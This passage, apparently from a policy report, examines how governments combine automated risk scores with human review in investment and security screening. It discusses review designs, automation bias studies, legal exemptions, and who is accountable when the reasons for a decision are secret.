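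| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force | Perhaps, unless the tool is part of a national security system | Perhaps, with the same exception |

The engineer's best argument under the GDPR would be that the flag itself was a decision. If officials opened an in-depth review of every flagged deal without reading the file, the software would in effect have imposed months of delay, and SCHUFA suggests that an early step can count as a decision when later ones follow almost automatically. The authority would answer that the delay fell on the company, that officials made every later decision, and that the GDPR does not apply because the matter concerns national security. SCHUFA does not settle any of these points.

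Other organisations may score the same engineer in the same month. From July 2027, a German bank will need meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse an account for the purchase. The regulation uses the word "customer", which ordinarily includes companies, but the rule is in an article about personal data and a court might read it more narrowly. If the engineer flies to Germany to sign the contract, staff must individually review any match in the passenger data. Once the new travel permit system starts, a person will have to make any decision to refuse the €20 permit.

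The legal guarantees are therefore weakest for the largest decision. Under European law, a woman who lost a €10 phone contract has a right to learn how the software assessed her, but an investor who loses a company worth hundreds of millions may not. The investor's case probably received more human attention, since a minister and several officials will probably have read the file. But that attention comes from the importance of the case and from investment law, and the rules on automated decisions would do little to preserve it if workloads grew.

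### The governments' reasons

Governments offer two main reasons for the exemptions. The first is about who has the power to make the rules. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and *Recital 24* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the Act's exclusion partly on that provision. The recital also cites the special operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it. In the United States, federal law excludes national security systems from most of OMB's authority over information security and makes defence and intelligence officials responsible for many of them.

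The other reason is secrecy. If an agency tells a hostile buyer that it was flagged, and why, the buyer may learn what an intelligence service knows or how to avoid detection next time. British law lets organisations set aside many data protection rights, including those on automated decisions, when this is required to safeguard national security. A minister can sign a certificate as evidence that the exemption is needed.

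Critics accept that national security justifies some secrecy but worry that authorities will invoke it too broadly. The Verfassungsblog analysis reports fears that authorities will use it to cover ordinary border management, and notes that member states share no common definition of the term. It also cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several governments used, as a bad precedent for invoking national security to avoid oversight.

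Secrecy is a convincing reason to withhold notices and explanations, but a much weaker reason to skip human review. An official with a security clearance can read a flagged file, check the evidence and reject the score without telling the buyer anything. Urgency might occasionally justify acting before an official has checked the file, though investment reviews last for weeks.

Under British law, police and other law enforcement bodies that make a fully automated decision can withhold the usual safeguards, including telling the person about it, for reasons such as national security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

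## Which review designs let a person change the result?

A law can require meaningful human involvement, but the agency still has to decide what reviewers see, in what order, and how long they get for each file. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly in medicine and online experiments, and hardly ever on people who vet investments. Breast cancer screening is probably the best comparison, because specialists there look for a few dangerous cases among many, using software that scores each image. The main difference is that investors, unlike tumours, can arrange their deals to get a low score.

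### Judging before seeing the score

In one design, the reviewer reads the file and records a provisional grade with a reason before seeing the software's score. The reviewer can then change the grade, but the system keeps both answers. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, which is the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust it too little.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and judge whether each defendant was guilty. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the last one contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

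Most of that advantage disappeared at the next step. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer, but nearly half chose "medium", halfway between the answer the evidence supported and the AI's. Hiding the assessment also reduced accuracy when the AI was correct, since 35.1% of those who judged first were right in both of the other cases, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's answer.

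If a reviewer's first judgement differs from the score, an agency that uses this design should therefore not leave the reviewer to resolve the disagreement alone. It can send the file to a second person, who sees the first judgement as it was before the score influenced it.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this general kind did not reduce bias in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks take scarce time, can become a formality, and can make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

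A language model and its human reviewer each need to assess a case before seeing the other's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% on average when they consulted the model first, 82% when they consulted it second and 75% without it. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. But when the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, it gave the same three diagnoses as the doctor 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked alone, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and may follow that instruction more faithfully, but an agency can avoid the problem by running the model before the reviewer has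 written anything.

A German breast screening programme uses a version of the design that takes very little extra time. A radiologist reads the images without help, and the software shows an alert only if the radiologist clears images it has rated highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts among 260,739 women. They accepted about half, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every eleven alerts. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the programme found 17.6% more cancers with the software than without it. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, and its maker took part in the study.

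This design works less well in the search for unfiled deals. Reviewers there open a file because the software flagged it, so they already know the score was high. The agency could hide this by mixing unflagged deals into the pile. In the invented example of 5,000 deals, adding 100 unflagged deals to the 109 flagged ones would make it hard to guess which had been flagged. But it would nearly double the reading, and the share of dangerous deals in the pile would fall from about 8% to 4%, which would make those deals easier to miss.

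Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the software's output is useful even if it doesn't improve the decision, because it shows what the software changed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Having their first answers made it possible to count the 384 errors they corrected and the 46 right answers they changed to wrong ones. An investment agency could keep the same tally for facts it can later verify, such as who owned a fund.

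### A second reader

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each breast image. In Germany they do so independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague. The second reader can catch what the first one missed unless both make the same mistakes, which is likely if they have already seen the same automated score.

The benefit of having two reviewers also depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two reviewers go through the 109 flagged deals, and each recognises 84% of the dangerous ones and wrongly escalates 10% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are as follows.

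| Invented example: who can escalate a deal | Dangerous deals escalated, out of 9 | Harmless deals escalated, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 7.6 | 10 |
| Either of two reviewers | 8.8 | 19 |
| Only both together | 6.4 | 1 |

A second reviewer can make the system less safe if both reviewers must agree before any action is taken. Medical evidence also shows how much the rule for settling disagreements matters. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a pooled analysis of more than a million examinations, covers programmes in which the software acts as an independent reader. The change in the number of women called back for more tests ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, partly because the programmes used different rules.

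In real files, reviewers will tend to make the same mistakes, since a well-hidden owner is hard for everybody to find. Two people with different backgrounds, such as an engineer and a specialist in the buyer's country, will probably share fewer mistakes than two people from the same office.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2024) also notes that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they lack experienced radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tried to reduce the work by using a score to decide which images needed a second reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports the results for 105,915 women. The score-based approach found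 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and radiologists did 44.2% less reading.

Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the cancers that screening missed also matter. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the group with AI had 12% fewer cancers that appeared between screening rounds, though this could be due to chance. The radiologists also saw the software's findings while they read, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing. Still, it is good evidence that a programme can assign its second readers mainly to high-scoring scans without finding fewer cancers. Investment reviewers would need to be more careful, because a buyer who knows that low scores get only one reader has a reason to seek a low score.

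### What the screen shows

A reviewer who sees only "62 out of 100" can accept or reject the number but can't easily find what is wrong with it. The screen could instead list the facts that raised the score, each with the date of the information and a link to the source document. It could also show how the score would change if a doubtful fact were false.

Giving reasons for a score helps only if reviewers can check them. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. An analyst can check "The register lists this company as a 6% owner" by opening the register, but checking "The buyer's intentions appear commercial" would take as much work as the original assessment.

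The screen should list missing information separately. If Allegheny County's child-welfare tool had distinguished "none found" from "not checked", staff could have spotted its false zeros more easily. For an investment review, the list might include an unread contract or an owner whose latest accounts are three years old.

Uncertainty is harder to display honestly. A language model can attach "90% confident" to any conclusion, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* points out that the probability a model assigns to its next words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct. An agency could calibrate a model's confidence about ownership by checking many of its answers against company registers, but too few outcomes are known to do the same for hostile intent. For intent, telling the reviewer that the rating rests on, say, three loosely similar cases would be more honest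 than showing a percentage.

The most effective display may not be the one reviewers prefer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people examine an AI system's plan for a writing task. Showing the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental effort, although participants described another design as more helpful for giving feedback to the AI. Writing tasks are very different from security screening, but the result is a reason to test displays on files with known errors as well as asking staff which they prefer.

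### Sending a case to someone who can judge it

A common rule is that software may clear a case but not refuse one. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, applies this rule to visas. Its *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister, says that models approve straightforward cases and never automatically refuse anyone. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), straightforward cases include certain people whom Canada has approved in the past ten years, and the system distributes other files among officers by complexity. The system doesn't recommend refusals either (IRCC, 2022), so an officer who refuses someone isn't simply confirming a machine's proposal.

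This protects applicants from a refusal that no human considered. It protects applicants less if the software leaves them out of the easy group, because an officer may treat that as a warning. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a study that found automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, a finding supported by immigration lawyers' experience. The British visa grades had a similar problem. An agency can reduce it by hiding the software's sorting from officers and by checking whether similar applicants get different results in different queues.

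A rule against refusing an investment on a score alone would add little at the final decision, because the law already requires evidence and a responsible official. It would matter more if it also covered the decision to open a long investigation, which can delay the buyer by months.

Software can also abstain, giving no score when a case is unlike those it was built on or when important data are missing. This avoids a score that looks certain when the software has no basis for judging the case. The developer of a statistical model can measure how far a new case lies from past ones and set a limit beyond which the model gives no score. A fixed-rule system can withhold the total when the ultimate owner is unknown.

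Abstention may also affect how people treat the scores they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then received no advice on two questions. Both groups received advice on the final two questions. Among self-rated experts, 53.3% of those who had experienced abstention switched to the advice, compared with 38.2% of those who had not. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower after abstention (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), but that difference may have been due to chance.

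This result is somewhat encouraging, because investment analysts probably resemble the self-rated experts, and experts often reject good advice. But the advice in the experiment was always sound. If the software's remaining scores were wrong, greater acceptance would do harm. The agency also has to make sure that nobody treats a missing score as a low one. A file without a score should go to a person automatically, with the reason for the abstention at the top.

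A referral trigger is a condition that sends a file to a country specialist or the foreign ministry, regardless of the score or the first reviewer's opinion. Sensible triggers might include a state-owned company buying a port, the first deal from a country after a change of government, or a sole supplier of a military part having an owner from a country of concern. The DP World case is the best argument for such triggers, because experienced officials decided that nothing in it needed escalation. No experiment seems to have tested them in investment review, so the argument for them rests on examples like this one.

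Too many triggers would overwhelm the specialists, and they would start to approve files without reading them. Foreign ministries also have their own interests, such as avoiding a quarrel before a summit. The agency should therefore ask them specific questions about the buyer and its government, and record their views on diplomatic consequences separately from the threat assessment.

### Time to disagree

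All of these designs fail if reviewers have no time to use them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, AI support improved performance overall, but the pathologists accepted bad advice in about 7% of their consultations with the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though there were few cases. It did move their answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong.

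An agency can limit the number of files each reviewer handles in a day, but it then has to decide what to do with the rest. U.S. Bank had only 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the penalty notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. The bank capped its alerts to match its staffing, so investigators never saw the cases above the cap.

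A limit on how many files each reviewer handles should therefore not change how many files are flagged. When flags exceed capacity, the remaining files should wait in a visible queue until the agency adds staff or a senior official raises the threshold for flagging and signs for that decision. This approach is less comfortable for managers because someone has to admit that the agency will examine fewer cases.

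Disagreeing with the system should also take reviewers no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. The task was labelling data, which has little in common with reviewing a national security file, but the finding supports the complaint about Britain's IPIC tool, which reportedly requires reviewers to explain their decision only when they reject its recommendation.

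The remedy is to require the same short explanation for accepting a flag as for rejecting it. At five minutes each, explanations for all 109 flagged deals would take about nine hours a year. An immigration official with 60 recommendations a day would need five hours a day, so an agency with that workload could require explanations in a random tenth of cases, whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. Reviewers can copy stock phrases or have a language model write the explanation. Asking for one fact and the page where it appears makes this a little harder and gives a supervisor something to check.

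### Planted cases

Airports directly test whether screeners are paying attention. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. The system gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure their performance. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding one.

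*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched screens full of letters for a rare T or O, sometimes with extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, the planted trials raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, all the planted targets were of one kind, and students got no better at finding the other kind. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from feedback alone.

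An investment agency could plant invented files, such as a purchase in which a state-owned company controls the buyer through two relatives of its chairman. It could also take a harmless past deal and give it a score that is much too high or too low. The second method tests oversight better because the agency knows which overrides are right.

Adding ten planted files to 109 flagged deals would raise the share of dangerous or apparently dangerous ones from 8% to 16%, which might keep reviewers alert, but it would measure each reviewer's performance imprecisely. If one reviewer caught eight of the ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 97%. The agency would need several years of results, or results pooled across the team, before judging anyone. It would also have to stop staff from contacting real companies or foreign governments about a fictional deal. Since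 planted cases train people to find what the designers thought of, the designers should keep changing them.

### Checking the deals that nobody flagged

Planted cases test the reviewers. To test the score, the agency has to examine some deals that it didn't flag. With the looser threshold in the invented example, one dangerous deal remains among 4,891 unflagged ones. If auditors chose 100 of these at random and read them perfectly, they would have a 2% chance of including the dangerous one:

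100 / 4,891 ≈ 0.02.

If the agency missed one deal each year, ten years of such audits would have only about a 19% chance of finding any of them. The agency would therefore learn almost nothing about rare threats from a clean audit.

Auditors can improve their chance of reviewing a missed deal by choosing the kinds of deals the score is most likely to get wrong. Suppose 400 of the unflagged deals involve a new technology, an unusual ownership structure or a file with important gaps, and there is a 60% chance that the missed deal is one of them. A random audit of 100 of those 400 would then have a 15% chance of including it, and an audit of all 400 would have a 60% chance. These figures depend on the auditors' guess about which deals the score is likely to miss, which could be wrong.

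Deals just below the threshold also deserve attention. When U.S. Bank tested transactions just below its own threshold, about half of one year's sample led to suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN, which clearly showed that the threshold was too high. An investment agency would rarely get such a clear result, because it has far fewer hostile buyers than a bank has suspicious transactions.

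Random audits are still useful for finding common errors. If the software listed the wrong owner in 5% of unflagged files, a random sample of 100 would contain about five such errors, which an analyst could confirm from company records. The agency would learn how reliable its data were even if it found no dangerous deal. It could use 80 of its 100 audits on unusual or poorly documented deals and choose the other 20 at random, which would also give it some chance of noticing a problem nobody thought to look for.

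### One deal through the combined design

Suppose a Norwegian fund wants to buy an American company that makes pressure sensors. Norwegian pension schemes own most of the fund, and a company from a country of concern owns 6%. Most of the sensors go into factory machinery, but the US Navy uses one type in submarines and has no other supplier. The fund files a notice with CFIUS.

On the first day, software traces the fund's owners and gives the deal 31 out of 100, well below the threshold of 50, because the buyer is from an allied country and the worrying stake is small. The reviewers don't see the score yet. The software also lists what it couldn't find, including a side letter between the fund and its 6% investor, which the fund's lawyers mentioned but did not supply.

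Two reviewers read the file separately over the next three days. The first rates the threat low and the vulnerability high, and writes that the answer depends on whether the small investor can obtain technical information. The second finds a news article in the investor's language reporting that a state-owned group bought the investor in the spring, and rates the threat medium.

The reviewers then look at the score and the reasons for it. The software had treated the investor as private because the commercial database still listed last year's owner. The reviewers correct the error in the agency's own records and tell the vendor, so the next analyst doesn't encounter it. The corrected score is 44, still below the threshold.

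The file goes to a country specialist at the State Department anyway because two triggers apply: the reviewers disagreed about the threat, and an investor from a country of concern would hold part of the Navy's only supplier. CFIUS staff ask what the state-owned group does with foreign technology and whether Norway could help enforce conditions. Meanwhile, they ask the fund for the side letter.

A week later, the specialist answers that another company in the group has passed designs to its country's navy, and that Norwegian regulators can make the fund disclose changes in its ownership. The specialist adds that a refusal would embarrass the Norwegian government just before a summit. This has no bearing on the threat, so CFIUS staff put it in a separate note about how to announce the result. The side letter turns out to give the small investor the right to visit the fund's companies every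 three months.

That right matters more than the 6%, but neither the percentage nor the score reflected it. The member agencies clear the purchase under a mitigation agreement. The investor gives up its visits and all technical reports, the fund promises to disclose any change in its owners, and the company keeps supplying the Navy. A named official approves the result and the reasons for it.

| Stage | What goes in the record |
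|---|---|
| Software output | Score, version of the software, sources and their dates, missing documents |
| First judgements | Each reviewer's grades and reasons, with the time, before either saw the score |
| After the score | Any changed grade and the reason, errors found, corrections sent |
| Referral | Which triggers applied, the questions, the specialist's answers |
| Decision | Who decided, on what evidence, which conditions and why |
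| Later | Whether the parties kept the conditions, and any fact that proved wrong |

Darapaneni and colleagues call an auditable chain of this kind "decision–action lineage", with minimum fields for each stage from source data to effect. In the sensor case, it lets a later reader see that the score was too low, which reviewer noticed, and what evidence changed the result. A file that contained only the final clearance would not show whether the reviewers had caught the problem or been lucky.

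Automatically clearing cases that scored below 50 would have let the small investor keep its visits. A strict ban on owners from countries of concern would have blocked a purchase that was acceptable with conditions. The combined design did better, but the example was invented to suit it. If the article had never appeared and the fund had concealed the side letter, both reviewers would probably have agreed with the score.

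### Delay, and what software could clear alone

Second readers, referrals and audits use up some of the time that governments buy software to save. If a second reviewer spent two days on each of the 347 filings that CFIUS received for 2025, that would take almost 700 working days, or roughly a year's work for three full-time analysts. Finding three more people with the right clearances and experience could be harder than paying them.

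The effect on investors would be smaller, because much of the extra work can be done in parallel. In the sensor deal, the two reviewers read the file during the same three days, and the specialist answered while the staff waited for the side letter, so everything fitted easily within the 45-day review. A slow ministry could still cause delays, so each referral needs a deadline. If the specialist misses it, a senior official should decide whether to proceed without an answer, since automatic clearance would reward the ministry for not responding.

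The agency could also follow MASAI and give only some deals a second reader, but it shouldn't choose them by score alone, because the sensor deal scored low. A deal should get a second reader if its score is high, if it meets a trigger, or if the software abstains. The rest could have one reader, with a random few sent to a second as a check.

Clearing cases without a human reader would save the most time. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if their software had automatically cleared the 56.7% of examinations that it tagged as normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, because the software's alerts on other examinations led to so many detections. But it would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists diagnosed among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group. A health service might reasonably accept one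 missed cancer in about 7,700 cleared examinations in return for finding many more elsewhere, but a government screening for hostile purchases might not accept the same rate, because one mistake could expose a weapons programme.

Automated screening is safest for unfiled deals, because they have no safe harbor and the government can still review a deal that the software wrongly dismissed. Software could drop most of the thousands of candidate deals if staff audited the ones it dropped. For filed deals, Congress could make automatic clearances provisional for, say, a year, but this would give investors less of the certainty they file to get.

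A person should also be able to check the facts behind an automatic clearance. For example, the software might clear a fund to raise its passive stake in a paint wholesaler from 12% to 14% if the fund's owners are all known and unchanged, and the wholesaler has no government contracts, sensitive data or property near a military site. If any of those facts were missing, the software would have to abstain.

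A past approval isn't enough to clear a new case. U.S. Bank had a rule that stopped new alerts on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the new activity looked. A limited 2013 review of three of the bank's alert rules found that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A fund that CFIUS cleared in March can have a new owner by June, so the software would have to check the owners again for every deal and send the file to a person if it couldn't check them.

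## Who answers for a screening decision when the reasons are secret?

Suppose software clears a fund without detecting that its owner has changed, and a busy official signs the clearance. If the fund later passes submarine designs to a foreign navy, investigators will find that official's name within an hour, but they will need much longer to find out who decided that the software needn't recheck ownership. If the file is classified, the public may never learn that software was involved.

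### The person nearest the mistake

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this official's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even if the operator had little control over the system.

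One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps in 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made things worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged on the morning of the accident.

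This kind of blame can also lead to criminal liability. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software did not recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the backup driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Green describes a case closer to screening, in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should answer for the case, because a more careful investigation might have cleared the man. The vendors should answer for the software's design, and the department's leaders should answer for deciding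 to use a tool that was nearly always wrong.

Responsibility for a bad investment clearance divides in the same way. A reviewer who ignored a document in the file should answer for that. If the score treated an unknown owner as harmless, its designers and testers should answer for the error. The senior official who adopted the score without checking that reviewers could catch such errors also bears responsibility, despite never having seen the deal.

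Reviewers probably take more of the blame when the reasons are secret. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has studied the causes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. The news broke almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the operators largely escaped blame. A bad investment clearance is more likely to become public suddenly, through a leak or a scandal, while the evidence about its causes stays classified. The reviewer could not then publish the file to show that the score was misleading or the workload impossible.

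### Approval before anyone uses the score

Green proposes requiring an agency's leaders to defend an algorithm before anyone uses it. The agency would have to show in a written report that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, that the one it has chosen is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. Developers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption.

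The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Federal agencies could invite public comments, as they already do for new regulations. Staff would still answer for their own conduct, but leaders could no longer blame them for failing at a task nobody had shown to be possible.

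Most of the first stage would work under secrecy. An agency can give analysts with security clearances a set of files with known errors, count how many they catch, and put the results in a classified report. The second stage is harder, because the public can't comment on a method it can't see. A congressional committee could approve the report in a closed session, but its members would depend heavily on the agency's account.

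Green's standard for trustworthiness is a bigger obstacle. It requires transparency about an algorithm's code, training data and development, and excludes algorithms that agencies hide from public scrutiny. If an algorithm fails that standard and the decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. A strict reading would rule out using a classified score in any decision to block a purchase. It would leave more room for using one to sort unfiled deals, which needs less discretion, but only if rigorous research shows that the score helps.

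That strictness makes sense for the courts and welfare offices that Green mainly discusses, where most of the evidence can be public. It is less convincing for investment review, because the reasons would be secret with or without software. An auditor can at least rerun a secret score on the same file, which nobody can do with an analyst's first impression. A workable version of the proposal would keep the weights and intelligence sources classified but have the agency publish the score's purpose, the results of the oversight tests, and the name of the official who approved its use.

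### What Congress and the auditors can see

After the Dubai ports dispute, Congress tried to make particular people answer for CFIUS clearances. The *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007* required the Treasury and the agency leading each case to certify that a cleared deal left no unresolved national security concerns. Floyd (2025) argues in *Take the Money and Run* that this raised the political stakes, because if a certified deal later proves dangerous, opponents can use it against a sitting president.

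Later amendments weakened the certificate, as a comparison with the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565* shows.

| | 2007 law | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| What it says about the reasons | Identifies the factors that determined the result | Certifies that all relevant factors received "full consideration" |
| Lowest-ranking signatory after an investigation | Deputy secretary | Assistant secretary |
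| How it reaches Congress | After each deal | CFIUS may send a month's certificates together |

At the 2025 rate, a monthly bundle would cover about 20 deals. The certificate still identifies officials who answer for each case, and an assistant secretary has far more control over the process than a junior analyst. But it does not identify who designed a score or chose to use it. The 2007 wording might have revealed that a score had mattered, whereas an official can truthfully certify "full consideration" without mentioning one. No certificate covers an unfiled deal that staff drop before any formal review, although a score is most likely to affect the outcome at that stage.

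Congressional leaders and the heads of the relevant committees can ask for a briefing, classified if necessary, once CFIUS has finished with a deal. The intelligence committees also receive the Director of National Intelligence's threat analysis, which must identify gaps in the intelligence. The statute doesn't require CFIUS to send them the software's scores, but if they had those too, their staff could look for deals that the software had rated low risk and the intelligence agencies had rated high risk.

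CFIUS's annual report has a classified and a public version. The committee says the law requires the report to include the number of unfiled deals it identified and the number it flagged for further review. The 2025 public report gives the number identified only as "thousands". Congress could ask for an exact count and for the number of flags that came from software, but the current reporting requirements don't mention scores or overrides.

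Auditors can look inside the process. The 2007 law ordered the Treasury's inspector general to find out why the department had not sent Congress required reports, and GAO reported in 2024 on how CFIUS handles mitigation agreements. GAO could also report on a score without disclosing how it weighs each factor. Its cargo audit published how often the rules had rated real finds as high risk, but not the weight of each rule. Auditors of an investment score would have few known outcomes to compare it with, but they could still count overrides, check a sample of ownership data, and ask whether anyone had tested the tool before adopting it.

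Inspectors general and GAO also have limits. The Treasury Secretary can stop Treasury's inspector general from pursuing an audit that needs certain national security information, although Congress must receive notice. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the State and Defense Departments, which both sit on CFIUS. Each inspector general covers one department, but a CFIUS score might use data from several. GAO can follow a score across departments, but its audits are occasional and can take a year or more.

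### What the company got in Ralls

Suing is the only other way for a company that loses a deal to find out why. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without first filing with CFIUS. The sites were near airspace the US Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) puts Ralls's loss on the sale at $6 million.

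Ralls had met officials and given them evidence, but it had never learned what their concerns were. In July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that this process was inadequate. According to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, the court held that Ralls had a right to know what action the government intended and what unclassified information it relied on, and to rebut that information. The government could still withhold classified evidence.

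The ruling gives companies a chance to correct mistakes in the unclassified evidence, such as a wrong owner or a map that shows a site closer to a base than it is. But it is narrow. According to JD Supra, it doesn't let a company challenge the President's final decision, and Ralls had a property interest because it had already completed the purchase. Most buyers file before they close, so they may have no such interest to lose. McCusker also considers suing CFIUS itself nearly pointless, because the President can issue an order that replaces the committee's.

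The government later gave Ralls unclassified documents, and the two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether a fair hearing would have changed the result.

It is unclear how much Ralls would help a company learn about a score. If the President relied on an unclassified score, the company could argue that the score was part of the evidence. But if the score only brought the deal to an analyst's attention, the President would be relying on what the analyst found afterwards rather than on the score. Companies that have already closed an unfiled deal have the best claim to see the evidence, but even they might never learn that software had picked them out.

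If an agency adds even one secret intelligence report to a score's data, it may have to classify the score, even if the other inputs are newspaper articles and company filings. It could avoid this by calculating the score from public data alone and keeping the intelligence in a separate assessment. The company being screened could then see and dispute the score.

If a case does reach court, the judge can read classified evidence in private, but the company's lawyers can't respond to it, so the judge would hear only the government's explanation of how the score worked.

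### One form and nine years

Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how long secrecy can keep a simple mistake from being corrected. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form about Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. According to a Just Security article by an expert witness who testified for her, the form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should not appear. The agent instead ticked the lists on which she should appear, and accidentally put her on the no-fly list.

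In January 2005, officers at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained Ibrahim, who was using a wheelchair. The authorities later let her fly, but the government revoked her student visa and she could not return. She sued, and the case went to an appeals court twice and took $3.8 million worth of lawyers' time, according to LexisNexis' *DOJ Cries 'Terror' in Visa Lawsuit to Cover Up FBI Blunder* (2014). Midpage's case summary, *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, lists disputes over state secrets among the delays. The government eventually conceded that she posed no threat.

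The agent did not discover his mistake until lawyers questioned him for the case, about nine years later, according to Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014). He misread written instructions and admitted it, but blaming him alone would make him a moral crumple zone. Somebody designed a form on which a tick meant "no", and the FBI apparently had no check that compared the ticks with what the agent intended. Other officials resisted disclosure for years. They may have had good reasons to protect the way watchlists work, but those reasons don't seem to cover a misread form.

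The case involved no score, but a computer would have treated the wrong entry exactly like a correct one. The case was unusually easy to settle once the facts came out, and Just Security warns that courts will face harder disputes when the error is less blatant. An investor who thinks officials have misjudged its intentions cannot point to a wrongly ticked box.

The judge's remedy would suit investment screening well. In an order quoted by Papers, Please! (2014), a site that campaigns for the right to travel, the judge told the government to correct every list and database that held the error and to certify that it had done so. The judge noted that this would not reveal anything classified. CFIUS could likewise certify that it had corrected a buyer's ownership record wherever the error had spread, without disclosing what else was in the file.

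### Remedies that keep the secrets

An unclassified summary gives the buyer a rough idea of the concern. If it reads "We are worried about the 6% investor's access to technical reports", a fund can offer to remove that access, even if the worry came from an intercepted call. A useful summary isn't always possible. In its 2025 report, CFIUS said it could not give a meaningful unclassified summary of the intelligence agencies' view on whether foreign buyers were coordinating purchases of critical technology. Officials also write these summaries themselves, and they have a reason to leave out weak evidence.

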